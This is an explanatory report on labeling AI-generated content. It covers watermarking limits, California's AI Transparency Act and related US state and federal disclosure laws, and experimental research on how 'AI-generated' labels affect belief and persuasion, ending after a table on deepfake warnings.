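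An editor can reasonably use a detector that guesses whether content is AI-generated to decide which pictures to examine first. The detector's result alone is weak grounds for failing a student or accusing a photographer of lying.

### Open-weight models and missing marks

Better watermarks alone cannot ensure that output from open-weight models is marked, because anyone with suitable hardware can run these models themselves. NIST points out that watermarking is usually a separate step in the software around a model, not part of the model itself. A company that runs its own image generator can make sure that this step always happens, but users who run a model on their own computers control the software and can skip it.

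Researchers are looking for ways to build output marking into a model's weights, which NIST lists as an area that needs more work. But even when developers have trained a model to mark its output, a limited amount of further training may remove that behavior. This approach also would not address unmarked models that people have already downloaded, since developers cannot recall those copies.

A missing mark therefore proves nothing about where a file came from. If the flood picture has no label, it may be a photograph. It may also have come from an open-weight model, a company outside the four that Google's website covers, or a tool that did not yet add marks. Or it may have had a mark that was lost after the picture was made. So Google's website reports only "watermark not detected", and OpenAI's checker gives no verdict when it finds nothing.

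Photographers can also use labels to help show that a real picture is real. Some camera makers support Content Credentials, which let a camera sign a photograph of a flood, for example, when it takes it. The signature is useful evidence as long as the record survives. But most genuine photographs still have no signature, so a missing one is not evidence that a picture is fake.

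## What does California's AI Transparency Act require?

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies that make generative AI systems to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the pictures, video and sound those systems produce, and to offer a free tool for reading it. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must show users the information in the marks. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must add similar marks to genuine recordings by default. The Act does not require a visible label on the content or any mark in text.

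### How legislators built the Act

An April 2026 bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), describes the state's approach as a three-step plan: label AI-generated content "fake", label much of the genuine content "real", and display the labels online. The plan has taken four bills so far:

- **2024:** Senator Josh Becker's SB 942 created the Act. It applied to AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and was due to start on January 1, 2026.
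- **2025:** Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 853 postponed the start to August 2, 2026. It also added duties for platforms and for websites that share AI models, both from 2027, and for camera makers from 2028.
- **2026:** Becker's SB 1000 rewrote the AI companies' duties. Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, and it took effect at once. Wicks's AB 2713 became law the same day and rewrote the platforms' duties before they had begun.

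When Newsom signed AB 853, he urged legislators to fix "technical feasibility issues" before the Act took effect, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). They missed that deadline, so the original rules applied for 59 days before the changes replaced them. Some legal guides describe only the original rules, including Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), which came out a day after those rules started.

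The table compares the original rules, from the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), with the text of SB 1000 that CalMatters (2026) publishes.

| | August 2 to September 29, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies covered | Those with over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any whose generative AI system is open to the public in California |
| Visible label | Company must offer users the option | No duty |
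| Hidden mark | In content the system created | In content the system created or altered, except by minor edits |
| Free checking tool | The company's own "AI detection tool" | A "disclosure verification tool", which another company may run |
| Licensee who disables the mark | Company must revoke the license within 96 hours | Company must end the license or send a notice within 72 hours |
| Exemptions | Video games, television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences", if users did not generate them | Video games that users did not generate; assistive technology until 2029 |

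### Why legislators dropped the visible label

Under the original rules, a company had to let users add a visible label, or "manifest disclosure", to their content. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) gives the main reason for dropping this requirement: visible labels would be easy to fake and could confuse people. Becker added that visible labels encourage viewers to assume unlabelled content is authentic. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, wrote that offenders reportedly label real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere first.

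The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), the advocacy group that sponsored AB 853, wanted to keep the option of visible labels. It argued that they are still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from, and that in most cases this benefit outweighs the risk of misleading them.

The change probably makes little difference to deception, because the original rule let users choose whether to add a label, and a forger would never have added one. Honest users lose more, since companies no longer have to offer them a label that is hard to remove. Becker's worry about unlabeled content also applies to the platforms' notices, which start in 2027. If a website flags some pictures as AI-made, people may well trust the others too much.

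### What the hidden mark must contain

The hidden mark, or "latent disclosure", must give the following information, either in the file or through a link to a permanent website:

- the name of the AI company
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it
- from January 1, 2029, whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities

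SB 1000 added the last two items on the list, which does not include the user's name. If someone uses AI to add a boat to a genuine photograph, the mark should now describe the picture as altered.

The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with the company's verification tool and follow widely recognized industry standards. Meeting all these conditions with one method is hard, since signed records are easily lost and watermarks hold little data. Because the law permits a link, a watermark needs to hold only enough data to lead a reader to the full record. Using both methods is probably the safest way to comply.

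Companies must do all this only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The original Act applied this limit separately to the mark's contents and its durability. SB 1000 applies it to the whole duty, which gives companies a broader defense if their marks are easy to remove.

### From the image generator to the viewer

Suppose someone posts the AI-made picture of a flooded subway station on a large social network. The duties at each point are as follows:

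1. **The AI company** must put the hidden mark in the picture. It must also provide a free, public tool that can tell whether its own system made or altered a given file. People must be able to upload the file or paste a web address, and other software must be able to use the tool without going through the company's website.
2. **The person who posts the picture** owes nothing under the Act. An early version of AB 853 would have banned software made mainly for removing hidden marks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), but legislators left that ban out of the final law.
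3. **The platform** has no duty until January 1, 2027. From then on it must look for provenance data and tell users whether the data identifies the picture as AI-made. It must also name the AI system and let users inspect the data. It may not knowingly strip the data from the picture, as far as that is technically feasible.
4. **The viewer** can use what the platform provides or check the picture with the AI company's tool. The tool is less useful if the viewer doesn't know which company to try, since each one has to recognize only its own system's content.

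The law therefore does not guarantee that anyone sees a label before 2027. From 2027, viewers should find one on the platform, but not necessarily on the picture itself. The first version of AB 853 required platforms to show a conspicuous label. The final text of AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) requires an interface that "reliably indicates" AI content and makes the details "clearly and conspicuously available", but does not prescribe wording or position. A platform could probably comply with an icon that opens a panel of details, although a court might expect something more prominent.

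These duties apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million unique monthly users. A messaging service counts only if a user can send something to more than 100 people at once. If a friend emails the flood picture or a small local website publishes it, nobody has to show the viewer anything.

Platforms can also ignore marks that do not follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. This may let them ignore a company's private watermark, even though it is more likely than a signed record to survive the upload. AB 2713 may reduce this problem because platforms must now look for data "otherwise associated with" a picture as well as data inside or attached to the file. Those words could include a record that a company keeps in an online database.

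Under AB 853, a platform could have let users inspect the data by downloading the picture with its record attached, and copyright owners privately complained that this would encourage piracy. AB 2713 also settled this dispute by letting platforms offer the record alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. This also makes it harder for a forger to attach a genuine photograph's record to a fake.

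### Marks on genuine photographs

From January 1, 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders must by default add a hidden mark with the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The mark need not include location. Users must have a choice about the mark, which presumably means they can turn it off. The rule applies to devices that a manufacturer "first produced" for sale in California on or after that date. On a plain reading, a phone model from 2027 would be exempt even if shops still sold it in 2028.

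Manufacturers objected to this part of the law in particular. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) called AB 853 premature, and TechNet (2025), another industry association, warned that rigid rules could undermine C2PA's unfinished work on standards. Late amendments removed several duties on platforms and camera makers (California Senate, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). Camera makers now have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and in line with widely adopted specifications. This largely addresses the objection, but it lets industry standards bodies decide much of what the law requires in practice.

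### What happens when a licensee strips the mark?

Suppose an AI company licenses its image generator to an advertising agency, and a programmer at the agency disables the step that marks images as AI-generated. The AI company finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

The AI company has 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday, to end the agency's right to use the system or send it a notice of the violation. If the company sends the notice at the last minute, the agency then has 96 hours, until 9 a.m. the following Monday, to restore the mark or stop using the system and any copies. The agency must also tell the company which it has done. If the agency does not reply, or admits that it did neither, the company must report it to the state attorney general. SB 1000 sets no deadline for that report.

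Unmarked pictures could therefore keep appearing for a week after the AI company discovered the problem. Under the original rules, the AI company had to revoke the license within four days, and the agency then had to stop using the system.

The 72-hour period begins only when the AI company knows what an identifiable licensee has done, and SB 1000 does not require the company to investigate. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the company must also tell licensees about their obligations when it grants the license. If the agency offers its modified generator to the public, the agency probably becomes a covered provider itself and takes on the full set of duties.

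The option to send a notice instead of ending a license was added late. In June 2026, GitHub, a website where programmers share code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in objecting to a draft that required AI companies to end the license. Open-source licenses are meant to be permanent, so that people can safely build on shared code.

The coalition's argument did not convince everyone who cares about free software. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) replied that some open licenses let a distributor add conditions, and that others already end when someone breaks their terms. He also argued that widely used AI systems are not free software. The final text gave the coalition most of what it wanted, because a developer can now send a notice and leave the license in place.

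### Text, small edits and video games

The Act does not require a mark on a chatbot's written answers, even though its definition of generative AI includes systems that write text. A recording of an AI voice reading the same answer aloud needs a mark because it is audio. An AI-made picture of a typed letter presumably needs one too, because it is an image.

SB 1000 also exempts "minor modifications", which are sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, removing noise, converting a file to another format, and changing brightness, contrast or color. An app that uses AI to brighten a photograph does not have to mark it, but an app that uses AI to erase a person from the background does.

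The list classifies edits by technique rather than effect, which makes it simple to apply but sometimes gives odd results. Cropping always counts as minor, even though cropping a weapon out of a protest photograph could completely change its meaning. CITED asked for more precise descriptions of the editing techniques. Legislators removed "resampling", a common step in audio processing, from an earlier list, so it may now require a mark even when listeners hear no difference.

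The final law exempts only products that exclusively provide video games not generated by users. A studio can sell a finished game with AI-made scenery without marking it, but a game in which players make their own pictures with AI probably does not qualify. A March draft had limited the exemption to games that could not produce realistic images, and a June draft restored the original wording, which also covered television, streaming and films.

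Films are no longer exempt, but a film studio that uses its own private AI system still has no obligations under the Act, because the public cannot use that system.

### Assistive technology and privacy

Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, pointed out that some people with ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech. Marking this audio would present their own words as synthetic and might reveal a disability. The group asked for an exemption for audio tools, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of SB 1000, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Becker feared that other companies would abuse an exemption, so he initially proposed only a field in the mark to identify assistive technology.

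The final law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until January 1, 2029, then requires them to add marks that identify them as assistive technology. A company that falsely claims this status faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, ten times the usual amount. The exemption only postpones the privacy problem, since anyone who reads such a mark could guess that the speaker has a disability. It also does not help people who speak through a general-purpose voice generator.

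For other users, the main privacy concern is that a hidden record could identify whoever made a picture. SB 1000 bars the verification tool from revealing anyone's personal information without their express consent. An artist might consent to get credit for a picture, but the company must first warn them that nobody can remove the information from copies already in circulation.

Companies may not collect or keep personal information from the tool's users, or from the files those users check, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply. They also may not require such information as a condition of access. Google's public detector requires users to sign in, and it is unclear whether that is strictly necessary.

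Under these rules, the AI company might still be able to identify who made a picture by matching the unique identifier and exact time in the mark with an account in its records. SB 1000 does not require the company to delete those records.

### Small developers and open-weight models

Legislators removed the threshold of 1 million users so that the Act would also apply to people who download and modify open systems. Becker argued that adding marks under existing standards costs little compared with developing a model. This argument is convincing for a company that trains its own model, but less so for a hobbyist who adapts someone else's over a weekend.

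The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* estimated that the original Act applied to perhaps a dozen companies, all of which could afford lawyers. It argued that under the new definition of "covered provider", anyone who publishes a modified image model that people in California can download has the same duties as Google. The post was based on an August draft, but the final law uses the same definition.

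Small developers can avoid the cost of running their own verification tool by sending users to another company's. That tool must recognize the developer's marks, and users must be able to reach it through the AI system's interface. This works for a small website, but model weights on their own have no interface for a link.

A harder problem is that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its marking step. The blog post describes two possible readings of the law. Either marking is not technically feasible for these models and they are exempt, or nobody may publish them in California. A reading between these two seems more likely, because a developer can feasibly include a marking step that is on by default, even though users can remove it. But the statute is not explicit about this, and a hobbyist cannot easily afford a legal opinion.

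From January 1, 2027, websites that share AI models may not knowingly offer a system that does not add the required marks, whatever the size of the website or the developer. When this rule was written in 2025, it covered only models with more than 1 million users, but it now covers nearly every public model that makes images, video or audio. A cautious website might require developers to certify that their models add the marks, or block downloads in California.

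TechNet, which supported SB 1000 on condition of further changes, also asked for an exemption for systems sold to businesses. It argued that an AI company could otherwise be liable for content that its customers' users make without its knowledge. The final law doesn't include this exemption, although a system that only one firm's employees can use is probably not open to the public.

### How the Act fits with European rules

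The European Union's AI Act also requires AI companies to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. A voluntary EU code of practice sets out how to do this. Three chairs of the group that drafted the marking part of the code said that the California law had helped them write it and that the two sets of rules were aligned. Their statement appears in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Josh Becker, which is friendly to the law. Despite the date in the title, both sets of rules were due to start on August 2.

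The alignment lets a company use much the same marking system in both places. The code also allows open-source developers to simply tell users about good practice in their documentation. GitHub's coalition cited this as a model for California, and SB 1000 moves toward it by including the option of sending a notice.

Unlike California's act, European law covers text. For small edits, European law exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the original, whereas California's act lists particular techniques.

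The largest difference concerns visible labels. In Europe, an organization that uses AI to make a realistic fake video of a real person must generally tell viewers clearly that it did so. California's AI Transparency Act does not require this of the organization, although other state laws may.

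## Which other laws require people to be told about AI?

No general federal law requires labels on AI-generated content or on chatbots. Some state laws require disclosure, but each applies only in a particular situation, such as when a chatbot could be mistaken for a person or an advertisement features a performer who does not exist. California's AI Transparency Act places its main duty on the companies that make AI tools, while most of the laws below apply to the business or campaign that uses AI and require a notice that people can see or hear.

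The table sorts the main rules by what triggers them. The January 2027 dates follow from California's usual practice of having new laws take effect on January 1 of the next year.

| Trigger | Where | Duty | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks if a chatbot is human | Utah | Disclose the AI | Division of Consumer Protection | May 2025 |
| Chatbot could mislead a reasonable customer | Maine | Clear notice | Attorney general | September 2025 |
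| The same, at a very large company | California, AB 1609 | Clear notice and access to a person | Public prosecutors | January 2027 |
| Any companion chatbot conversation | New York | Notice at the start and every three hours | Attorney general | November 2025 |
| Companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable user | California, SB 243 | Clear notice | Injured users, by suing | January 2026 |
| Child uses a companion chatbot | California, SB 1119 | Repeated notice | Public prosecutors and injured children | July 2027 |
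| Invented performer in an advertisement | New York | Conspicuous notice | None named | June 2026 |
| Invented performer or voice, used prominently | California, SB 1050 | Clear notice | Prosecutors and probably misled buyers | January 2027 |
| Political advertisement with a damaging fake | Florida | Fixed disclaimer | Prosecutors and the elections commission | July 2024 |
| Large AI tool makes or alters media | Washington State | Hidden provenance data | Attorney general | February 2027 |
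| AI voice in a robocall | Federal | Consent and the caller's identity | FCC, states and recipients | February 2024 |

### Chatbots that could pass for people

In Utah, most businesses have to disclose that a chatbot is AI only if the customer asks. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), the question must be "clear and unambiguous". People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked when the conversation is "high-risk". The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* defines these as conversations in which the AI collects sensitive data, such as health or financial details, or gives personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a major decision. A doctor whose chatbot asks patients about their symptoms must therefore tell them that it is AI, in writing before a chat begins or aloud at the start of a call.

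This rule doesn't help customers who never suspect they are talking to a machine, because they won't ask. A safe harbor in the same law partly makes up for this. The Division of Consumer Protection, which AGORA's *Utah SB 226 (Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments 2025)* (2025) lists as the enforcer, cannot act against a business whose AI identifies itself at the start of the conversation and throughout it. A cautious company will probably do that, since its chatbot might not recognize every way of asking "are you real?"

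Maine requires businesses to disclose their use of AI chatbots to consumers, whether or not anyone asks. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) covers any chatbot "or any other computer technology" that a business uses with consumers in a way that could make a reasonable person think it is human. The statute has no exemption for small companies. In its guide *Maine’s New AI Transparency Law*, the compliance firm CompliancePoint interprets the statute broadly enough to include prerecorded messages.

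Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so a prosecutor has to show intent to mislead. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) gives the text of a newer law, which Governor Newsom signed on September 28, 2026. That law does not require proof of intent, but it covers only customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

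Under AB 1609, a company may never claim that its chatbot is human. If a reasonable customer might still think so, the company must give a clear notice in the same medium as the conversation, so a telephone bot presumably has to say it aloud. When a customer asks for a person, the company must also make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. The law exempts hospitals' patient communications, credit reporting agencies and some telephone and water services.

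Suppose a furniture chain calls its AI sales agent "Emma". In Utah, the chain can wait to disclose that Emma is an AI until a shopper asks whether Emma is a person. In Maine, it must give notice from the start if Emma's name and manner could lead a reasonable shopper to think she is human. In California, it will need a notice from 2027 if its revenue is high enough. A smaller chain there would break the 2019 law only if it intended to mislead people.

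Washington State's new rule for government chatbots is the simplest. From February 2027, agencies must tell people that they are dealing with AI, even when it is obvious, but can do so through a link to a separate page.

### Companion chatbots

New York has regulated companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations, since November 2025. At the beginning of a conversation, the operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do this more than once a day. If the conversation continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The rule covers adults as well as children, whether or not anyone is likely to be fooled. It exempts systems that businesses use only for customer service and those designed mainly for research or office work.

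California's first companion chatbot law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), generally requires a notice that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would think it was human. An adult who signs up for an app called "My AI Friend" might therefore never receive one. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. The law excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

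New York's version better suits people who know that a companion is software but may forget it as they become attached. California's is aimed at people who mistake a companion for a human, which is probably the smaller problem on apps that advertise themselves as AI.

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, brings California closer to New York's approach for children. The text printed by CalMatters (2026) requires a notice in language suited to a child, repeated "periodically" during long conversations. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the main protections for children, so they can no longer avoid these duties by not knowing who is a minor. They must also take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. The law exempts chatbots that colleges provide only for education or that employers provide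 only for work.

The new law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day by default, so a child with the default settings would never reach a three-hour reminder. Only a parent can change these settings. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other American law requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits.

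SB 1119 deletes the older duties toward known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but does not require its own notices for children until July 1. Between those dates, California would require a notice only if the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person. Operators may keep the three-hour reminders anyway, since New York still requires them.

Utah bars mental health chatbots from promoting a product during a conversation unless they clearly identify the advertisement (Future of Privacy Forum, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). Washington's governor signed a companion chatbot law, HB 2225, in March 2026.

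### Advertisements with invented performers

New York's law requiring disclosure of "synthetic performers" took effect on June 9, 2026, and was the first of its kind in the country, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). A synthetic performer is a realistic AI-made person who is not recognizable as anyone real, such as an invented customer in a toothpaste commercial.

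The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) puts the duty on a business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services. It must conspicuously disclose the synthetic performer if it has "actual knowledge" of one. A shop that honestly believed its advertising agency had hired an actor would not break the law. The law does not apply to:

- audio advertisements
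- advertisements in which AI only translates a human performer's words
- promotions for films, games and similar works that use the synthetic performer in the same way
- the newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that carry the advertisement

California's SB 1050, which became law in September 2026, covers synthetic voices as well as figures in advertisements, but only if they appear "prominently", for example by demonstrating the product or narrating the message (CalMatters, 2026). An AI-made crowd in the background needs no notice in California but may need one in New York. The California law also suggests wording for the notice, such as "no human performer is depicted". Broadcasters and websites do not have to stop running an unlabeled advertisement until they receive a court order.

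Jablon and Malouf (2026) noted in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA strongly supported SB 1050. The industry association TechNet objected to including audio, arguing that a spoken notice uses up scarce airtime and that the concern about synthetic performers is weakest in audio. The first argument has some force, since reading out the suggested wording takes about two seconds, or 13 percent of a 15-second commercial. The second is less convincing, because a radio listener has only the voice to go by.

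Lawyers also disagree about who can sue. TechNet warned of frivolous private lawsuits over whether a notice was clear enough, while WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) named SB 1119 as the only law of that session to allow private suits. TechNet is probably right that private suits are possible under SB 1050. The law doesn't mention them directly, but it allows enforcement through California's unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money sue.

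### Political advertising

More than two dozen states have laws on AI-made or manipulated content in election campaigns. Florida's, in force since July 2024, shows how narrow such a law can be. It requires a disclaimer when three conditions hold:

1. A political advertisement contains content made at least partly with generative AI.
2. The content appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen.
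3. Someone created it with intent to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue.

The advertisement must then state prominently that it was created "in whole or in part" with generative AI. In a video, this statement must stay on screen throughout, and in a recording, a speaker must read it clearly at the beginning or end. Whoever pays for, sponsors or approves the advertisement must comply, and failing to do so is a misdemeanor.

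A campaign that invents a video of its opponent taking a bribe needs to include the disclaimer. A campaign that invents a video of its own candidate speaking to a huge crowd probably does not, because the campaign does not intend to injure anyone. The video could still mislead voters about the candidate's popularity.

Washington State relies on candidates to enforce its 2023 law. A candidate misrepresented by an undisclosed fake can sue to stop it and seek damages. Officials therefore don't have to judge political speech, but a lawsuit may come too late if the fake appears just before the vote. Judges have also struck down some states' election rules on free speech grounds.

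There is no equivalent federal rule. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write one for AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed on-air AI disclosures for political advertisements on radio and television in July 2024, but it did not adopt them before its leadership changed in January 2025.

### Washington's provenance law

Washington State has followed California in requiring hidden marks. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) requires AI companies to include provenance data in images, video and audio that their systems create or materially alter, as far as this is commercially and technically reasonable. Nickelsburg (2026) reports in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* that Governor Bob Ferguson had asked legislators for a law against AI-generated misinformation.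 He signed the bill on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on February 1, 2027.

Washington's law is weaker than California's in most respects. It covers only systems with more than 1 million monthly users, a threshold California has dropped, and it exempts business-to-business uses. It places no duties on social media platforms or camera makers. The enacted text does not require companies to offer detection tools, although Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reported that they must.

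Companies must make the data difficult to remove, but using a common standard such as C2PA automatically satisfies that requirement. A company could therefore comply with a signed record that disappears when someone takes a screenshot.

Washington treats small edits more sensibly than California does. Both list cropping and color changes as minor, but Washington defines minor modifications as those that do not significantly change the content's apparent meaning. So a court could decide that using AI to crop a weapon out of a protest photograph is a material change.

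### Robocalls, intimate images and failed federal bills

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC ruled the next month that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies. The message must identify who is responsible for the call, and telemarketers must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

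The FCC's ruling does not require callers to disclose that a voice is AI, though the agency proposed requiring this in August 2024. Recipients can sue over unlawful robocalls, but since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial judges in these cases do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. They could still reach the same conclusion as the FCC, because the term "artificial voice" fits an AI voice well.

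Congress has dealt with one kind of AI-generated content by requiring its removal. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules. The Act does not require labels, which would do little for victims because the images can humiliate them even if every viewer knows they are fake.

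Bills for general labeling have failed. Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy's AI Labeling Act of 2023 would have required clear notices on AI-generated content and chatbots. Representative Ritchie Torres's AI Disclosure Act of 2023 would have required a fixed disclaimer on everything a generative AI system produced. The COPIED Act would have had NIST develop provenance standards and banned removing provenance data to deceive others. All three bills died when that Congress ended in January 2025, though the COPIED Act's sponsors reintroduced it later that year.

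### A cloned voice, with a duty on the tool maker or the user

Suppose a company advertises vitamins on a podcast using an AI copy of a well-known television doctor's voice. California's AI Transparency Act requires the maker of the voice generator to put a hidden mark in the recording. SB 1050 instead requires the advertiser to tell listeners when a commercial prominently features an invented voice. The table shows what each law would achieve from 2027, depending on who is selling and whose voice it is.

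| Commercial | Duty on the tool maker | Duty on the advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Honest seller, invented voice | Hidden mark | Listeners hear a notice |
| Honest seller, doctor's voice with his permission | Hidden mark | No notice required |
| Fraudster, doctor's voice without permission | Hidden mark, which may help investigators | No notice required, but other laws ban the imitation |
| Fraudster using an open-weight model with marking switched off | Probably no mark | The same |

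The advertiser's duty does not cover the original example, because California and New York both exclude recognizable people from their definitions of a synthetic performer. California therefore requires a notice for an invented narrator but not for a copy of a real doctor, even though the doctor's recommendation is more likely to persuade someone. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) explains that the state's SB 1111, also signed in 2026, gives people remedies against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness. These remedies protect the doctor, but if he has sold the right to use his voice, listeners may never learn that he did not record the message.

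Another California bill would have closed part of this gap by requiring advertisements to label AI-generated health professionals, including copies of real ones. A committee held the bill back in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026).

The tool maker's duty applies whether the generated voice imitates a real person or is invented, and it does not depend on the seller's honesty. But podcast listeners cannot hear the mark, and a large platform would have to display the information only if the mark survived the upload. The mark also does not show whether the doctor agreed. Washington's version of the duty may not apply if the vitamin company uses the voice generator under a business contract.

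The duty on the user is more useful for honest advertisers, because it puts the notice where customers will hear it. Extending it to copies of real people would fix its largest omission. The tool maker's duty is more useful against fraud, since a swindler will not announce that the doctor is fake but may well use a commercial generator that marks its output. Neither duty is much help against a swindler who runs his own model, so listeners then depend on the laws against fraud and impersonation.

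## Do labels change what people believe?

People who see an "AI-generated" label usually understand that AI made the content, and the label makes most of them believe it slightly less. It does little to make a written argument less persuasive, and it lowers trust in true content as well as false. Most of the evidence comes from online surveys in which people judge a few posts in a few minutes, so the effects may well be smaller in a busy social media feed.

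A legislature or platform might want a label to do any of four things:

- tell people how someone made the content
- warn them that the content is misleading
- make it less persuasive
- protect trust in genuine content

A label can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. A notice under the picture of a flooded subway station might correctly inform every viewer that the image is AI-made, but also lead some of them to trust an old, falsely captioned flood photograph further down the page.

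### Process labels and harm labels

Researchers distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had one in a small banner under the image. After unrelated tasks, people rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

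The table shows how much selected labels changed belief, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

| Label | Date | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | October 2023 | −0.14 |
| False | October 2023 | −0.23 |
| Manipulated | October 2023 | −0.27 |
| Altered, and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.34 |

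These effects are modest. A drop of 0.14 would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabeled group to about the 44th. Harm labels tended to reduce belief more, although the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" could be due to chance.

People rated an "AI-generated" label 0.65 standard deviations higher than a plain "could mislead" label for helping them understand how the image was made. But the "AI-generated" label had no measurable effect on their stated willingness to share the post.

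All the images in these experiments were misleading, so the results cannot show how labels affect harmless or accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested that in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In their first experiment, each person rated 16 headlines, half of them true. An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "False" label. The AI label's effect was about the same whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a chatbot had written it.

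### Does a label weaken an argument?

People can think a text is less accurate and still come to agree with it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which 3,861 British adults were shown a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had written it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 4.1 percent of the scale and made people less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for it. This is unusually good evidence about the general public because the sample came from randomly selected addresses, not from volunteers on a survey website.

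In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion more directly. They asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read an argument for it by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the argument, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

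The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, with an estimated effect of 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label might have removed up to about 18 percent of the persuasive effect, but probably not much more. According to the version published in 2026, 92 percent of people who were told who the author was believed it, so the small effect was not due to people missing the labels.

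Few people have firm opinions on the topics used, and calling the model an "expert" may have made the label less off-putting. A plain "AI-generated" tag on an argument about abortion or immigration could have a different effect. Still, the result makes sense, because readers can judge an argument by its reasons and evidence, and the author's identity does not refute either.

### Labeled deepfakes

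A video persuades people partly because they treat it as a record of an event. They often still rely on it after learning that AI made it, even though this should remove most of its value as evidence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video of a fictional official admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a deepfake and others saw a real recording of an actor. The table gives the percentage of participants in the second experiment who judged the official guilty because of the video.

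| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 89.7 |
| "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 62.5 | 82.1 |
| This video is a deepfake | 47.1 | 65.8 |

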